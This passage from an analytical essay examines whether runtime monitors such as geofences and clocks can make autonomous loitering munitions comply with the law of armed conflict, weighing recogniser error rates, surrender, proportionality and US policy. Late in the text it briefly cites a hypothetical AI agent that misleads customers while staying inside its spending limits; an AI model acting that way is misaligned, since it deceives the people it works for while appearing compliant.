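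Kwik gives a hypothetical example of a condition that reviewers might add later. During a month-long operation, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the recogniser misreads a traditional clothing pattern viewed from a particular angle. The reviewers had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. He suggests the reviewers could then ban the drones from regions where such clothing is common.

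A monitor could enforce that ban, but only after people had turned it into a map. It cannot judge what somebody is wearing without another recogniser. Other conditions differ in the same way:

| Condition set by the reviewers | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Use only in named regions | Yes, with a geofence |
| Search for no more than 40 minutes | Yes, with a clock |
| Launch only with a trained officer's approval | It can check the officer's credentials, but not the officer's judgement |
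| Use only where no civilians are present | It can check that an officer has declared the area empty, but not that it is |
| Attack only armoured vehicles | No, unless it can recognise them |

The existence of monitors might also change what the law requires of a commander. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that when technology makes additional precautions feasible, the legal standard for an attacker can rise. They are discussing AI tools that help people select targets, but the reasoning also applies to geofences. A military that could easily have fitted a geofence but did not may find it hard to argue that it took all feasible precautions.

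### One certificate, two error rates

Consider two versions of the munition with the same monitor, box, time limit and warhead. One has a recogniser that wrongly attacks 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it examines. The other has a better recogniser, with an error rate of 0.1 percent. Each munition encounters 30 civilian vehicles during its search. If p is the error rate, n is the number of civilian vehicles and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful attack is:

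1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By this calculation, a commander should expect about 26 wrongful attacks in 100 such searches with the worse recogniser and about three with the better one, even though both versions have the same certificate. If each civilian vehicle holds four people and the warhead kills them all, the expected number of deaths per search is about 1 with the worse recogniser and 0.1 with the better one.

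The calculation assumes that the munition finds no armoured vehicle before it has examined all the civilian ones. If there is one armoured vehicle, equally likely to appear at any point in the search, and the recogniser never misses it, the search ends earlier on average. The chances of a wrongful attack then fall to about 14 and 1.5 percent, but the ratio between the two versions hardly changes.

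The envelope does affect the result, because a smaller box or a shorter search exposes fewer civilians to the recogniser. Halving the search time might reduce the number of civilian vehicles from 30 to 15. Moving the box away from a main road might reduce it to six.

| Civilian vehicles encountered | Chance of a wrongful attack with a 1% error rate | With a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 6% |
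| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 15 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.6% |

Engineers can certify the size of the search area and how long the weapon may search it, but not how many vehicles will drive through the area during that time. A market day could double the traffic while the weapon stays within all its certified limits.

These figures have different implications for the two bans in Article 51. Biological weapons are the usual example of weapons whose effects cannot be limited, because an infection can spread long after the attack. The munition's certificate is good evidence that its effects can be limited. The monitor restricts where and when the munition can explode, the munition has only one warhead, and a reliable fallback that disarms the warhead would reduce the danger after the attack.

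The ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective is harder to comply with, as a 2007 ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shows. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb and killed seven people. At the range they were fired from, a rocket could land about 1,000 m from its aim point in any direction. The tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets under those conditions and treated them as an indiscriminate weapon.

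An engineer could have drawn a circle on a map and correctly certified that the rockets would land inside it. The attack would still have been unlawful, because the circle would have covered part of a city and nothing directed the rockets at military targets within it. The tribunal's finding depended on the range and the place, so the same rockets might have been lawful against an army in an empty desert.

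The munition has an advantage over the Orkan because its recogniser is supposed to find military targets inside the area. The size of that advantage depends on the recogniser's error rate. The envelope alone cannot show that the munition directs force at a lawful target.

The treaty gives no error rate above which a weapon "cannot be directed" at a military objective. It does not require perfection, and soldiers also misidentify vehicles. One reviewer might accept a 3 percent chance of a wrongful attack in each search and reject 26 percent, and another might reject both, but neither could make that decision from the certificate.

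### Adding a measured error rate

Supporters of runtime assurance can reasonably reply that reviewers could combine a proof about the envelope with a measured error rate for the recogniser. Reviewers would need to know how often the network fails, but would not need to understand how it works. The monitor would keep the weapon in the kind of area where testers had measured that rate.

The amount of testing is manageable. To keep the chance of a wrongful attack below 1 percent in a search with 30 civilian vehicles, the error rate must be below about one in 3,000 vehicles. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the system must classify about 9,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Much of the testing could use recorded images, which are far cheaper than flights.

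The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the recogniser makes no mistakes on the 9,000 test vehicles but always misidentifies one type of lorry that the test did not include. If a tenth of the vehicles in the box are of that type, a munition that encounters 30 vehicles has a 96 percent chance of meeting at least one such lorry. The errors are no longer independent, and the measured rate does not predict how often they will occur there.

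Shoker and Dorsey therefore call for testing in the context where a military will use a system, and want states to prove before deployment that the system can operate within the law. They would test the people, the interface and the pace of operations as well as the software. For the munition, the tests would include how officers choose the boxes. A recogniser tested on quiet country roads could perform much worse if officers under pressure started drawing boxes over towns.

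Kwik doubts that testing before deployment can ever be enough. Battlefields contain too many combinations of objects, light and angles to test, and small changes can cause failures that no human would expect. An enemy will also look for them. Structuring the environment can help, as clear signs and uncluttered roads do for driverless cars, but an army can rarely do this on ground that its enemy controls.

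Kwik's answer is to keep reviewing the weapon after it enters service, which he calls "Iterative Review". Most rules for a new review apply when somebody changes the weapon or uses it in a different way. In his drone example, neither had happened. The flaw had been in the software from the start, and people learned about it only from the deaths. Under Iterative Review, legal approval is provisional. The military collects data from each use, and reviewers revise their conditions as soon as they learn something important. Kwik presents this as good practice and does not claim that the law already requires it.

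Runtime assurance would suit this approach. Kwik proposes that weapons record their inputs and outputs, like an airliner's flight recorder, and a monitor could keep part of that record. If reviewers found a problem in one region, staff could add it to the forbidden areas in the monitor's map. This would be much faster than retraining and retesting the recogniser.

It would also reveal a badly wrong estimate quite soon. Suppose testers measured an error rate of 0.1 percent, but the true rate in the field is 1 percent. With 30 civilian vehicles in each search, the chance of two or more wrongful attacks in ten searches is about 78 percent, compared with about 3 percent if the testers' estimate were correct. A second wrongful attack would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong, but by then the munitions would have hit two civilian vehicles.

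The evidence also has to reach somebody who can see the pattern. In Kwik's example, each platoon knows of one or two incidents and may treat them as accidents, while a headquarters that received every report could see that the drones repeatedly attacked the same group of people. He cites research showing that American post-strike assessments have mostly checked whether the attack achieved its military aim. A munition destroyed in its own attack cannot photograph the result, so another aircraft or people on the ground would have to find out what it hit.

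Reviewers can also assess the recogniser as doing a person's job. The Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed a "functional" review, in which reviewers examine each legally regulated task that a weapon takes over from people. The munition's geofence and clock would provide much of the evidence that it stays within the area and time the commander chose. Reviewers would need separate evidence, mainly from tests, that the recogniser can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus.

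### Zones without civilians

The best argument for relying on an envelope is that if there are no civilians in the box, the weapon cannot attack any, however poor its recogniser is. This argument is consistent with the Red Cross's proposal to restrict some autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

Militaries already use a version of this idea. Under American policy, some homing missiles that find their target after launch do not count as autonomous weapons. The operator selects the target and relies on tactics to make it likely that nothing else will be in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. The basket is a kind of envelope, and using it safely depends on knowing what is inside.

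Keeping civilians out of a 4 km box for a 40-minute search is much harder than keeping them out for the few seconds that a homing missile may search. A car travelling at 15 m/s can drive from the edge to the centre in just over two minutes, and can cover 36 km during the whole search. Staff who want to be sure that the box will stay empty must either block the roads into it or know about every civilian vehicle within 36 km by road. This may be possible at sea, in a desert or along an evacuated front line, but it rarely is near an inhabited town.

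Even an imperfect check is useful. Suppose 5 percent of the boxes that staff declare empty actually contain 30 civilian vehicles each. With the 1 percent recogniser, the check lowers the chance of a wrongful attack from 26 percent to about 1.3 percent. That is a bigger improvement than replacing the recogniser with one that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

The monitor keeps the munition inside the area that staff have checked, and their survey would be of little use without it. The survey is still necessary, because the monitor alone might confine the weapon to a busy street. A certificate would have to assume that the area contains no civilians, with a named officer responsible for confirming this before each launch.

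This requires people who study where civilians are. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this figure and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

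A zone without civilians would also leave some legal difficulties, since soldiers who surrender inside it are protected too. Keeping the weapon to such zones would limit its military use as well, because the commander could not send the munition after armoured vehicles parked in a village, and an enemy who understood the restriction would probably park them there.

### What American policy requires

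A United States rule closely resembles an envelope with a fallback. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

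For the munition, a geofence and a clock could meet most of this requirement. If the enemy jams the radio link, the munition cannot consult the operator and must end the engagement. The directive requires only that testing and verification provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave this way. It does not require a mathematical proof or a separate monitor.

The Department of Defense treats the risk of hitting the wrong thing separately. Before development of an autonomous weapon formally begins, three senior officials must verify that its design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". The directive also defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A munition that destroyed a bus no one intended to target would have made an unintended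 engagement even if it stayed within its permitted area.

The directive assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no figures. It says minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. This does not settle whether a 3 percent chance of a wrongful attack would be acceptable.

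The approvals a weapon needs depend partly on how specifically a person chooses its targets. The loitering munition would count as autonomous because its operator selects only a general class, armoured vehicles. Under the directive, even a particular model of tank is too general to count as a target group selected by the operator. Senior officials would have to approve the munition before formal development and again before it entered service. Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review, including weapons that defend a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

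These rules also limit one advantage of runtime assurance, which is that developers can replace a learned component without repeating the proof about the monitor. The directive requires senior officials to approve a new version if its algorithms or intended targets differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. Changes made after the weapon's initial operational testing also need tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Retraining the recogniser so that the weapon attacks lorries as well as tanks would leave the geofence proof intact, but would almost certainly need a new approval.

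The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and as of early December the 2023 directive seems to be the latest public version.

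The memorandum gives reason to expect both faster adoption and continued demands for safeguards. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which nearly describes runtime assurance. Its definition of reliability, performing as required without failure under given conditions, is closer to what reviewers need to know about a recogniser.

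The memorandum also affects who may control the monitor, because it requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could still build a geofence into the munition, but it could not keep the ability to shrink the permitted area on its own after delivery. The military would have to approve changes to the envelope, including those prompted by a new legal review.

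Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried update would weaken existing protections. In his letter of 12 June to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. Shorter testing would make the measured error rate less reliable, because finding rare mistakes requires many tests. It would have much less effect on a proof about a geofence, which engineers complete by analysis.

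### What states have agreed at the UN

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has recommended similar limits, but they do not bind states. In its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, the group said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Its 2025 draft added the provisions on deactivation and self-destruction discussed earlier.

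The four limits are listed together, but a manufacturer would usually need more than one kind of evidence to show that a weapon meets them. A proof might cover duration, area and scale (if scale means the number of warheads or attacks), while the evidence for the limit on types of target would usually come from tests of a neural network.

A binding treaty could require separate evidence for each limit and set a maximum error rate, as the 1996 protocol does for mines that fail to self-destruct. The review conference of November 2026 extended the talks but gave negotiators no mandate to write such a treaty. Each state therefore decides what error rate its reviewers will accept, and Kwik notes that few states are open about how they conduct their reviews.

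## Which legal judgments cannot be written as an envelope?

A geofence works because the weapon's instruments measure everything the limit depends on. Several rules of the law of armed conflict depend on facts that no instrument on the weapon measures, such as whether a tank crew has surrendered or how much a commander needs the tank destroyed. An envelope can still keep a weapon from breaking such a rule, but only by forbidding every attack that might violate it, which for some rules leaves very few permitted attacks.

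### Situations the monitor cannot tell apart

Suppose the loitering munition finds an armoured vehicle standing in a field with its engine off. The crew may be waiting in ambush, in which case an attack would be lawful. Or they may have surrendered by radio to nearby infantry and be waiting inside for instructions, in which case an attack would be unlawful. The camera image, position and time are the same in both cases, so the monitor must either permit both attacks or forbid both. Permitting them risks killing people who have surrendered, while forbidding them also prevents a lawful attack on a crew waiting in ambush.

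The argument applies to any envelope. Let o(s) stand for the data that the monitor receives in situation s. An envelope that guarantees lawful attacks can permit an attack on data d only if:

the attack is lawful in every possible situation s where o(s) = d

A single unlawful situation that can produce the data d rules out the attack, however rare that situation is. A faster processor or a better proof does not help, because d is not enough to determine whether the attack is lawful.

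In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proves a general version, which he calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a condition must hold whenever a machine takes some action, the machine may take that action only when it knows that the condition holds. Here, a machine "knows" a condition if the condition is true in every situation that fits the machine's data. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even customers who have enough. Moses also applies the principle to courts. If a legal system must never jail an innocent person, the judge or jury must know that the defendant committed the crime before jailing them. *Silence* (2018) uses the same reasoning for computers that have to agree on whether to commit to a transaction or abort it. A computer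 may not commit if its data don't rule out that another is aborting.

Control engineers have a matching theorem about supervisors, which are programs that restrict a system by disabling some of its actions. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor that sees only part of what happens can exactly enforce a specification if and only if the specification is *observable* and *controllable*. Roughly, a specification is observable if the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same to it. It is controllable if events the supervisor cannot block never violate it.

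The legal rule is unobservable when a crew surrenders by radio, as in the earlier example, and it can also be uncontrollable when a crew surrenders too late. If a crew climbs out under a white cloth one second before impact, the camera may show this clearly, but there is no time to steer the munition away. Only disarming the warhead could still help.

Lawyers could object that no rule requires certainty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances" should recognise, as out of the fight. On this view, an attack on the surrendered crew might be an honest mistake rather than a violation, and an envelope could permit attacks that are lawful in nearly every situation that produces the same data. Somebody would then have to decide in what share of those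 situations an attack must be lawful, and engineers cannot derive that share from the treaty.

It is also unclear whose information counts. The infantry who took the radio call belong to the attacker's own forces, so the attacker knew about the surrender even though the weapon had no data on it. If only the munition's sensors counted, fitting a worse camera would make more attacks lawful. That is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which also requires care in the choice of weapon.

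### What each rule depends on

The table classifies each missing fact as physical (a good enough sensor could in principle detect it), intentional (it concerns what somebody means to do) or a value judgement.

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | What the monitor's data may leave out | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender (Article 41) | Whether the crew has clearly shown that it is giving up | Intentional, but shown by a physical signal |
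| Wounds (Article 41) | Whether the people inside can still fight | Physical |
| Civilians who fight (Article 51(3)) | What a civilian is doing, for what purpose, and whether it is over | Mostly intentional |
| Doubt (Articles 50(1) and 52(3)) | How much uncertainty counts as doubt | Value judgement |
| Hospitals that lose protection (Article 13) | Whether somebody is using the building to harm the enemy, and whether a fair warning has gone unheeded | All three |
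| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | The advantage the commander expects, and whether the civilian harm is excessive beside it | Value judgement that depends on the commander's plans |
| Precautions (Article 57) | What else the attacker could do, and at what cost | Physical and value judgement |

Article 41 covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies how states govern their security forces, notes that killing or wounding a combatant who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

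A wound is physical, but the munition cannot see it through armour. The rule makes surrender easier to detect by requiring a clear expression of the intention to surrender, but the munition can still miss that expression if it comes over a radio channel it does not monitor or from the far side of the vehicle.

Article 41 protects only people who refrain from hostile acts. A crew that is firing its gun is not refraining, and a sensor can detect gunfire, so an envelope that permitted attacks only on vehicles that are firing would remove most of the ambiguity about surrender. But it would also forbid attacks on every vehicle that is not firing, whether parked or moving, and a crew could still stop firing and climb out during the munition's dive.

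Sometimes the missing fact is a past event. Article 42 forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress but does not protect airborne troops. The two may look the same during descent, so the monitor would need data on what happened to the aircraft.

Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A man loading a lorry could be supplying either a mortar team or a market stall. A scanner might reveal the cargo, but his protection also depends on his purpose and on when he stops taking part. If he helps to fire the mortar on Monday and delivers vegetables on Tuesday, he may have regained his protection by then, even though he is driving the same lorry.

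The presumptions about doubt look easier to program, because they specify what to do when information is missing. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian under Article 50(1) and, under Article 52(3), presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. A monitor could refuse an attack whenever the recogniser's confidence fell below a set figure.

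The Protocol gives no such figure, and a good recogniser can still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose it correctly classifies 94 percent of armoured vehicles and 94 percent of civilian ones, and the box contains 5 armoured vehicles and 95 civilian ones. On average it labels 4.7 of the armoured vehicles and 5.7 of the civilian ones as armoured, so more than half of those it labels as armoured are civilian. The doubt about any one vehicle therefore depends on the mix of vehicles in the box as well as on the recogniser, and how much doubt is tolerable remains a value judgement.

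A civilian hospital loses its protection under Article 13 only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded. Under the article, it is not a harmful act for staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, for sentries to guard the building, or for soldiers to be there for medical reasons. A camera may therefore show armed soldiers walking into a hospital that is still fully protected.

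A monitor could check a signed record of the warning, and a clock could count down the time limit. But whether the soldiers are escorting a casualty or setting up a firing position depends on their intent, and whether two hours was long enough to evacuate an intensive care ward is a value judgement.

Proportionality is harder still, because perfect sensors would not be enough. An armoured vehicle might be beside a bus with four passengers in two different situations. In one, the vehicle controls a bridge that a brigade must cross within the hour to reach a besieged town. In the other, the vehicle has broken down far behind the front, and a ceasefire begins at midnight. Every person, vehicle and building near the munition could be in exactly the same place in both cases, which differ in the wider military situation and the commander's plan. An officer who knew both the situation and the plan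 would still have to compare the lives of four people with the use of a bridge, and the Protocol provides no common unit for that.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), which draws on engineering and law, similarly reports that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI systems. It adds that doing so is arguably not technically possible.

Precautions depend on the attacker's alternatives. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The legal answer can therefore differ between two identical scenes because, in one of them, a surveillance drone is free to watch the vehicle for five more minutes or a smaller warhead is available. Headquarters could send the monitor a list of available drones, but deciding whether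 five minutes is too long a delay for troops under fire requires a value judgement.

### Permitting too much and forbidding too much

An envelope can permit an unlawful attack or forbid a lawful one. Suppose 100 stationary armoured vehicles all produce the same data, and the crews of two have surrendered. If the envelope permits attacks on all 100 vehicles, it permits two unlawful attacks, and if it forbids them all, it forbids 98 lawful ones. If the munition gains a sensor that detects gunfire, and 30 of the vehicles are firing, the envelope can permit attacks on those 30. It still has to forbid attacks on the other 70, of which 68 would have been lawful.

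The Protocol restricts attacks but does not require anyone to carry them out, so blocking a lawful attack is not normally a violation. A no-strike check can therefore block all attacks on hospitals, even the rare ones that Article 13 would allow.

Refusing to attack can increase the expected harm to civilians. If the munition refuses, the commander may shell the vehicle with artillery instead. If the expected civilian deaths are 0.2 from the munition and two from the artillery, the refusal has increased the expected harm tenfold, although Article 57 favours the means that causes less. An envelope may also rule out the safer of two targets, leaving only the one beside a row of houses. In missile defence, holding fire can expose the defender's own population to the incoming missile. Article 58 requires states to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations as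 far as feasible, so a battery defending a city should hold fire only for a good reason.

As with false red crosses, the military disadvantage grows if the enemy can deliberately produce the data that rule out an attack. If crews learn that the munition never attacks a stationary vehicle that isn't firing, they will stop and hold their fire whenever they hear one of these munitions, and commanders may then loosen the envelope.

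### Declared war zones

Navies have already tried to replace judgements about targets with exclusion zones drawn on a map. *Exclusion Zones in the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* (Sivakumaran, 2016) divides the history of these zones into three phases. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan closed about a dozen coastal areas to outside ships, at least at night, and allowed force against ships that disobeyed an order to leave. When a French steamship entered one of these areas, a Japanese warship captured it rather than attacking it.

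The second phase began in the First World War. In February 1915, Germany declared a zone around Britain and Ireland in which it would try to destroy enemy merchant ships, and warned that it might hit neutral ships by mistake. By January 1917, it had enlarged the zone and announced that it would sink all ships it met there, with a narrow exception for American ships on a set route.

Sivakumaran quotes O'Connell, another scholar of naval law, who thought such zones served only to avoid the difficulty of identification "by supposing all contacts to be hostile". Writers of the period suggested that only ships helping the war effort would be in such waters. Sivakumaran replies that their suggestion turned a tendency into a blanket claim, and that attacks on neutral merchant ships followed.

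A submarine captain looking through a periscope might be unable to tell a neutral freighter from an enemy supply ship. Declaring a zone permitted him to sink both without helping him tell them apart.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, adopted in 1994, rejects this approach and begins the third phase. The manual is not a treaty, but several states have followed its treatment of zones in their own military manuals. Under paragraph 105, declaring a zone does not release a belligerent from its duties, and under paragraph 106, the same law applies inside and outside the zone. Sivakumaran concludes that a ship's presence in a zone may support an inference that it is hostile but should not create a presumption. The navy should not attack a ship merely for entering the zone, and should first order it to leave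 or place it under close control.

A state may enforce an exclusion zone much more narrowly than it declares it, as Britain did in the Falklands War of 1982. Britain announced that ships and aircraft inside the zone were liable to attack. According to Sivakumaran, its forces attacked no neutral ship there, and no Argentine merchant ship entitled to protection. They did attack a fishing vessel, the *Narwal*, but it was reporting the movements of the British fleet.

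The same reasoning applies to an engagement zone on land. A certificate that the munition attacks only inside its zone does not make anything in that zone a lawful target. Being there is even weaker evidence of hostility than being in a war zone at sea. The San Remo Manual requires belligerents to declare their zones at sea publicly, which lets neutral ships avoid them, but nobody tells civilian drivers where a munition is searching.

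Supporters of envelopes can fairly answer that an engagement zone only takes permissions away, whereas Germany's zone added them. This stops being true if anyone relaxes the checks on targets because the weapon is inside its zone.

### Choosing targets that raise fewer questions

One way to reduce the problem is to use the weapon only where the missing facts hardly matter. An incoming missile has nobody on board who could surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian. The remaining difficulties are telling whether the object is a missile, which the Patriot crew got wrong in 2003, and predicting where the debris will fall, which matters much less over open water.

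A military radar is easy to define in an envelope, because a munition can measure the frequency and pulse pattern of its signal. But a radar may have a crew, who can surrender, and an army can put one on the roof of a block of flats. The signal would be the same as from a radar in an empty field, so a monitor that checked only the signal could not distinguish proportionate attacks from disproportionate ones.

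Warships at sea are another candidate. Under Article 49, the Protocol's rules on attacks apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, so the San Remo Manual is relevant here. The manual treats enemy warships as military objectives, with a few exceptions. It also requires belligerents to give notice when they lay armed mines, unless the mines can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. This exemption is a precedent for easing one legal duty because of a physical limit built into a weapon, though the other duties concerning mines remain.

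Whether a merchant ship may be attacked also depends on facts that sensors may not detect. A neutral merchant ship may become a target if, for example, there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is carrying contraband and, after a warning, it "intentionally and clearly" refuses to stop. Radar can show that the ship kept moving, but not whether the crew heard the warning. If there is doubt about whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action, the manual requires attackers to presume that it is not. An area of sea that is empty when a search begins may also not stay empty. A fishing boat moving at 10 knots covers about 12 km during a 40-minute search, and the crew of a sinking warship become protected once they are in the water or in lifeboats and no longer fighting.

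### Drawing and updating the envelope for each mission

A person could also supply information that the weapon's sensors cannot. Before launch, the commander knows why the vehicle beside the bridge matters and whether a surveillance drone is free. The commander can draw a wide envelope for the vehicle beside the bridge and a narrow one for the broken-down vehicle, which gives the monitor different data for cases that look identical to the sensors.

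Blycha and colleagues describe a mission plan of this kind, with clauses that fix the area, the period and the classes of target. Onboard hardware applies the clauses even without a radio link, and the system has no authority beyond the plan's limits. Their worked example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. An outdated plan is more dangerous in a munition, because following it may kill somebody rather than waste a flight.

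A mission plan can contain only what people know or can estimate when they write it. If the target's crew surrenders 20 minutes after launch, the commander has to change the envelope during the flight. This requires a working link to the munition, enough time, and someone who learns of the surrender and realizes that the munition is heading for that crew.

Designers can reduce the dependence on the link by making each permission expire. Suppose permission to attack lasts two minutes and headquarters renews it every minute. Once the infantry report the surrender, headquarters stops renewing it, and the munition loses its permission within two minutes even if the enemy is jamming the link. However, jamming also blocks renewals for lawful attacks, so an enemy can stop every one of them within two minutes.

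People can become a bottleneck too. If each munition needs a decision every ten minutes and an officer takes two minutes over each decision, one officer can supervise five munitions. With fifty, the officer has 12 seconds for each decision. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a high volume of reviews can tire people into approving requests by reflex. Their design can limit the number of requests and record who approved each one, but it doesn't control how carefully that person thinks.

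An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an AI system has recommended, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to give advice. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask the commander, the last of which is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" This question invites the commander to raise something the procedure has left out, which a list of fixed conditions cannot do.

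### A cap on expected civilian harm

Designers could avoid comparing harm with advantage by setting a cautious limit on expected civilian deaths. The monitor would block any attack estimated to cause more than, say, 0.1 deaths.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the law supplied a function f(A), the greatest expected harm that would not be excessive for an attack with military advantage A. An attack with expected harm H would be proportionate if:

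H ≤ f(A)

The monitor has no value for A, so it compares H with a fixed cap h. This rules out every disproportionate attack only if h is no greater than f(A) for every advantage that might arise, so the least valuable target sets the cap. If f(A) is 3 for the vehicle at the bridge and 0.1 for the broken-down one, the cap has to be 0.1. The monitor then forbids a lawful attack with an expected harm of 1 on the vehicle at the bridge. Raising the cap to 1 permits that attack, but also permits one with the same expected harm on the broken-down vehicle, which would be disproportionate.

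A cap of zero avoids the comparison, because an attack expected to harm no civilians cannot cause excessive civilian harm. As with zones without civilians, somebody would have to establish that no civilians are within reach of the blast, including inside buildings. An officer could instead set a cap for each mission, which works until the expected advantage changes. If another munition has already opened the bridge, destroying the vehicle may no longer justify any civilian deaths.

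Caps also miss harm that accumulates across attacks. Fifty munitions that are each expected to cause 0.1 deaths are together expected to cause five, even if every attack stays within its cap. Whether a commander must weigh them as fifty attacks or as one is itself a legal judgement.

A cap also does not meet the duty to take precautions. If a slower approach from another direction would reduce the expected harm from 0.1 to zero with few drawbacks, Article 57 requires the attacker to take it. A cap works best as an extra barrier after people have looked for ways to avoid harm, and it becomes dangerous if they start to treat it as an amount of harm they are allowed to cause.

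### Can people make these judgements in advance?

Critics hold that humans must make such judgements. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law requires qualitative, context-dependent assessments that statistical inference cannot replace. Human Rights Watch fears that the protection of civilians will decline as militaries come to accept probabilities as legal assessments. A monitor that compares estimated civilian deaths with a cap would be open to this criticism.

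The briefing covers AI that helps people choose targets, but not autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch separately wants a binding treaty. It also describes people deferring to outputs whose errors they cannot see, which is evidence that adding a human approver is not enough.

Human Rights Watch also argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The same reasoning could apply to a weapon that nobody can recall. Article 57 requires cancelling or suspending an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who chose to launch a weapon that nobody could watch might not be excused by arguing that nothing became apparent.

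Assaad and Dorsey likewise insist that commanders cannot outsource their legal responsibility to technology, but they still want engineers to build legal requirements into it wherever feasible.

Blycha and colleagues defend what they call "judgment written in advance". The responsible person decides in the clauses which acts to permit, and the machine applies that decision at its own speed. They compare this to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, where the trade still belongs to the person who set the prices, even if that person is asleep when it happens.

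The comparison works well for responsibility but less well for the quality of the decision. The price is usually most of what a share trader needs to know, and a computer can read it exactly, but a commander needs to know much more than the conditions in the clauses. The trader also bears most of the loss from a badly written instruction, whereas civilians would bear the harm from a badly drawn envelope.

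Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that clauses can omit something important. In an example they take from the legal scholar Kolt, an AI agent runs a profitable online business by dubious means. They note that it could mislead customers while respecting a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. They propose adding software that assesses each act against a standard in ordinary language and refers doubtful cases to a person. In a munition, such software would have to recognise an excessive attack from the data on board, so it would face the same problem of identical data. Referring the case to a person would again need a working link.

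Official policies do not specify when a human must exercise judgement. The article on The Cove compares the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" with British and NATO wording on oversight, judgement and care. It also reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies whether an officer who draws an envelope 40 minutes before impact has exercised enough judgement or control.

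The Protocol gives defenders some support, because its proportionality rule already requires people to judge an attack before its effects occur. Artillery officers make this judgment whenever they fire at something they cannot see. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack supports the critics, because it applies when new facts come to light after that judgment.

A commander can decide in advance how much risk to civilians attacking a particular bridge would justify, but nobody can know then that a crew will still be fighting when the munition arrives, or that no bus will have stopped beside the vehicle. The longer the delay before the strike, the more likely it is that the decision is outdated. If there is a 1 percent chance in any given minute of an event that would make the attack unlawful, the chance that at least one has happened is about 0.2 percent after ten seconds, 1 percent after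 a minute and 33 percent after a 40-minute search.
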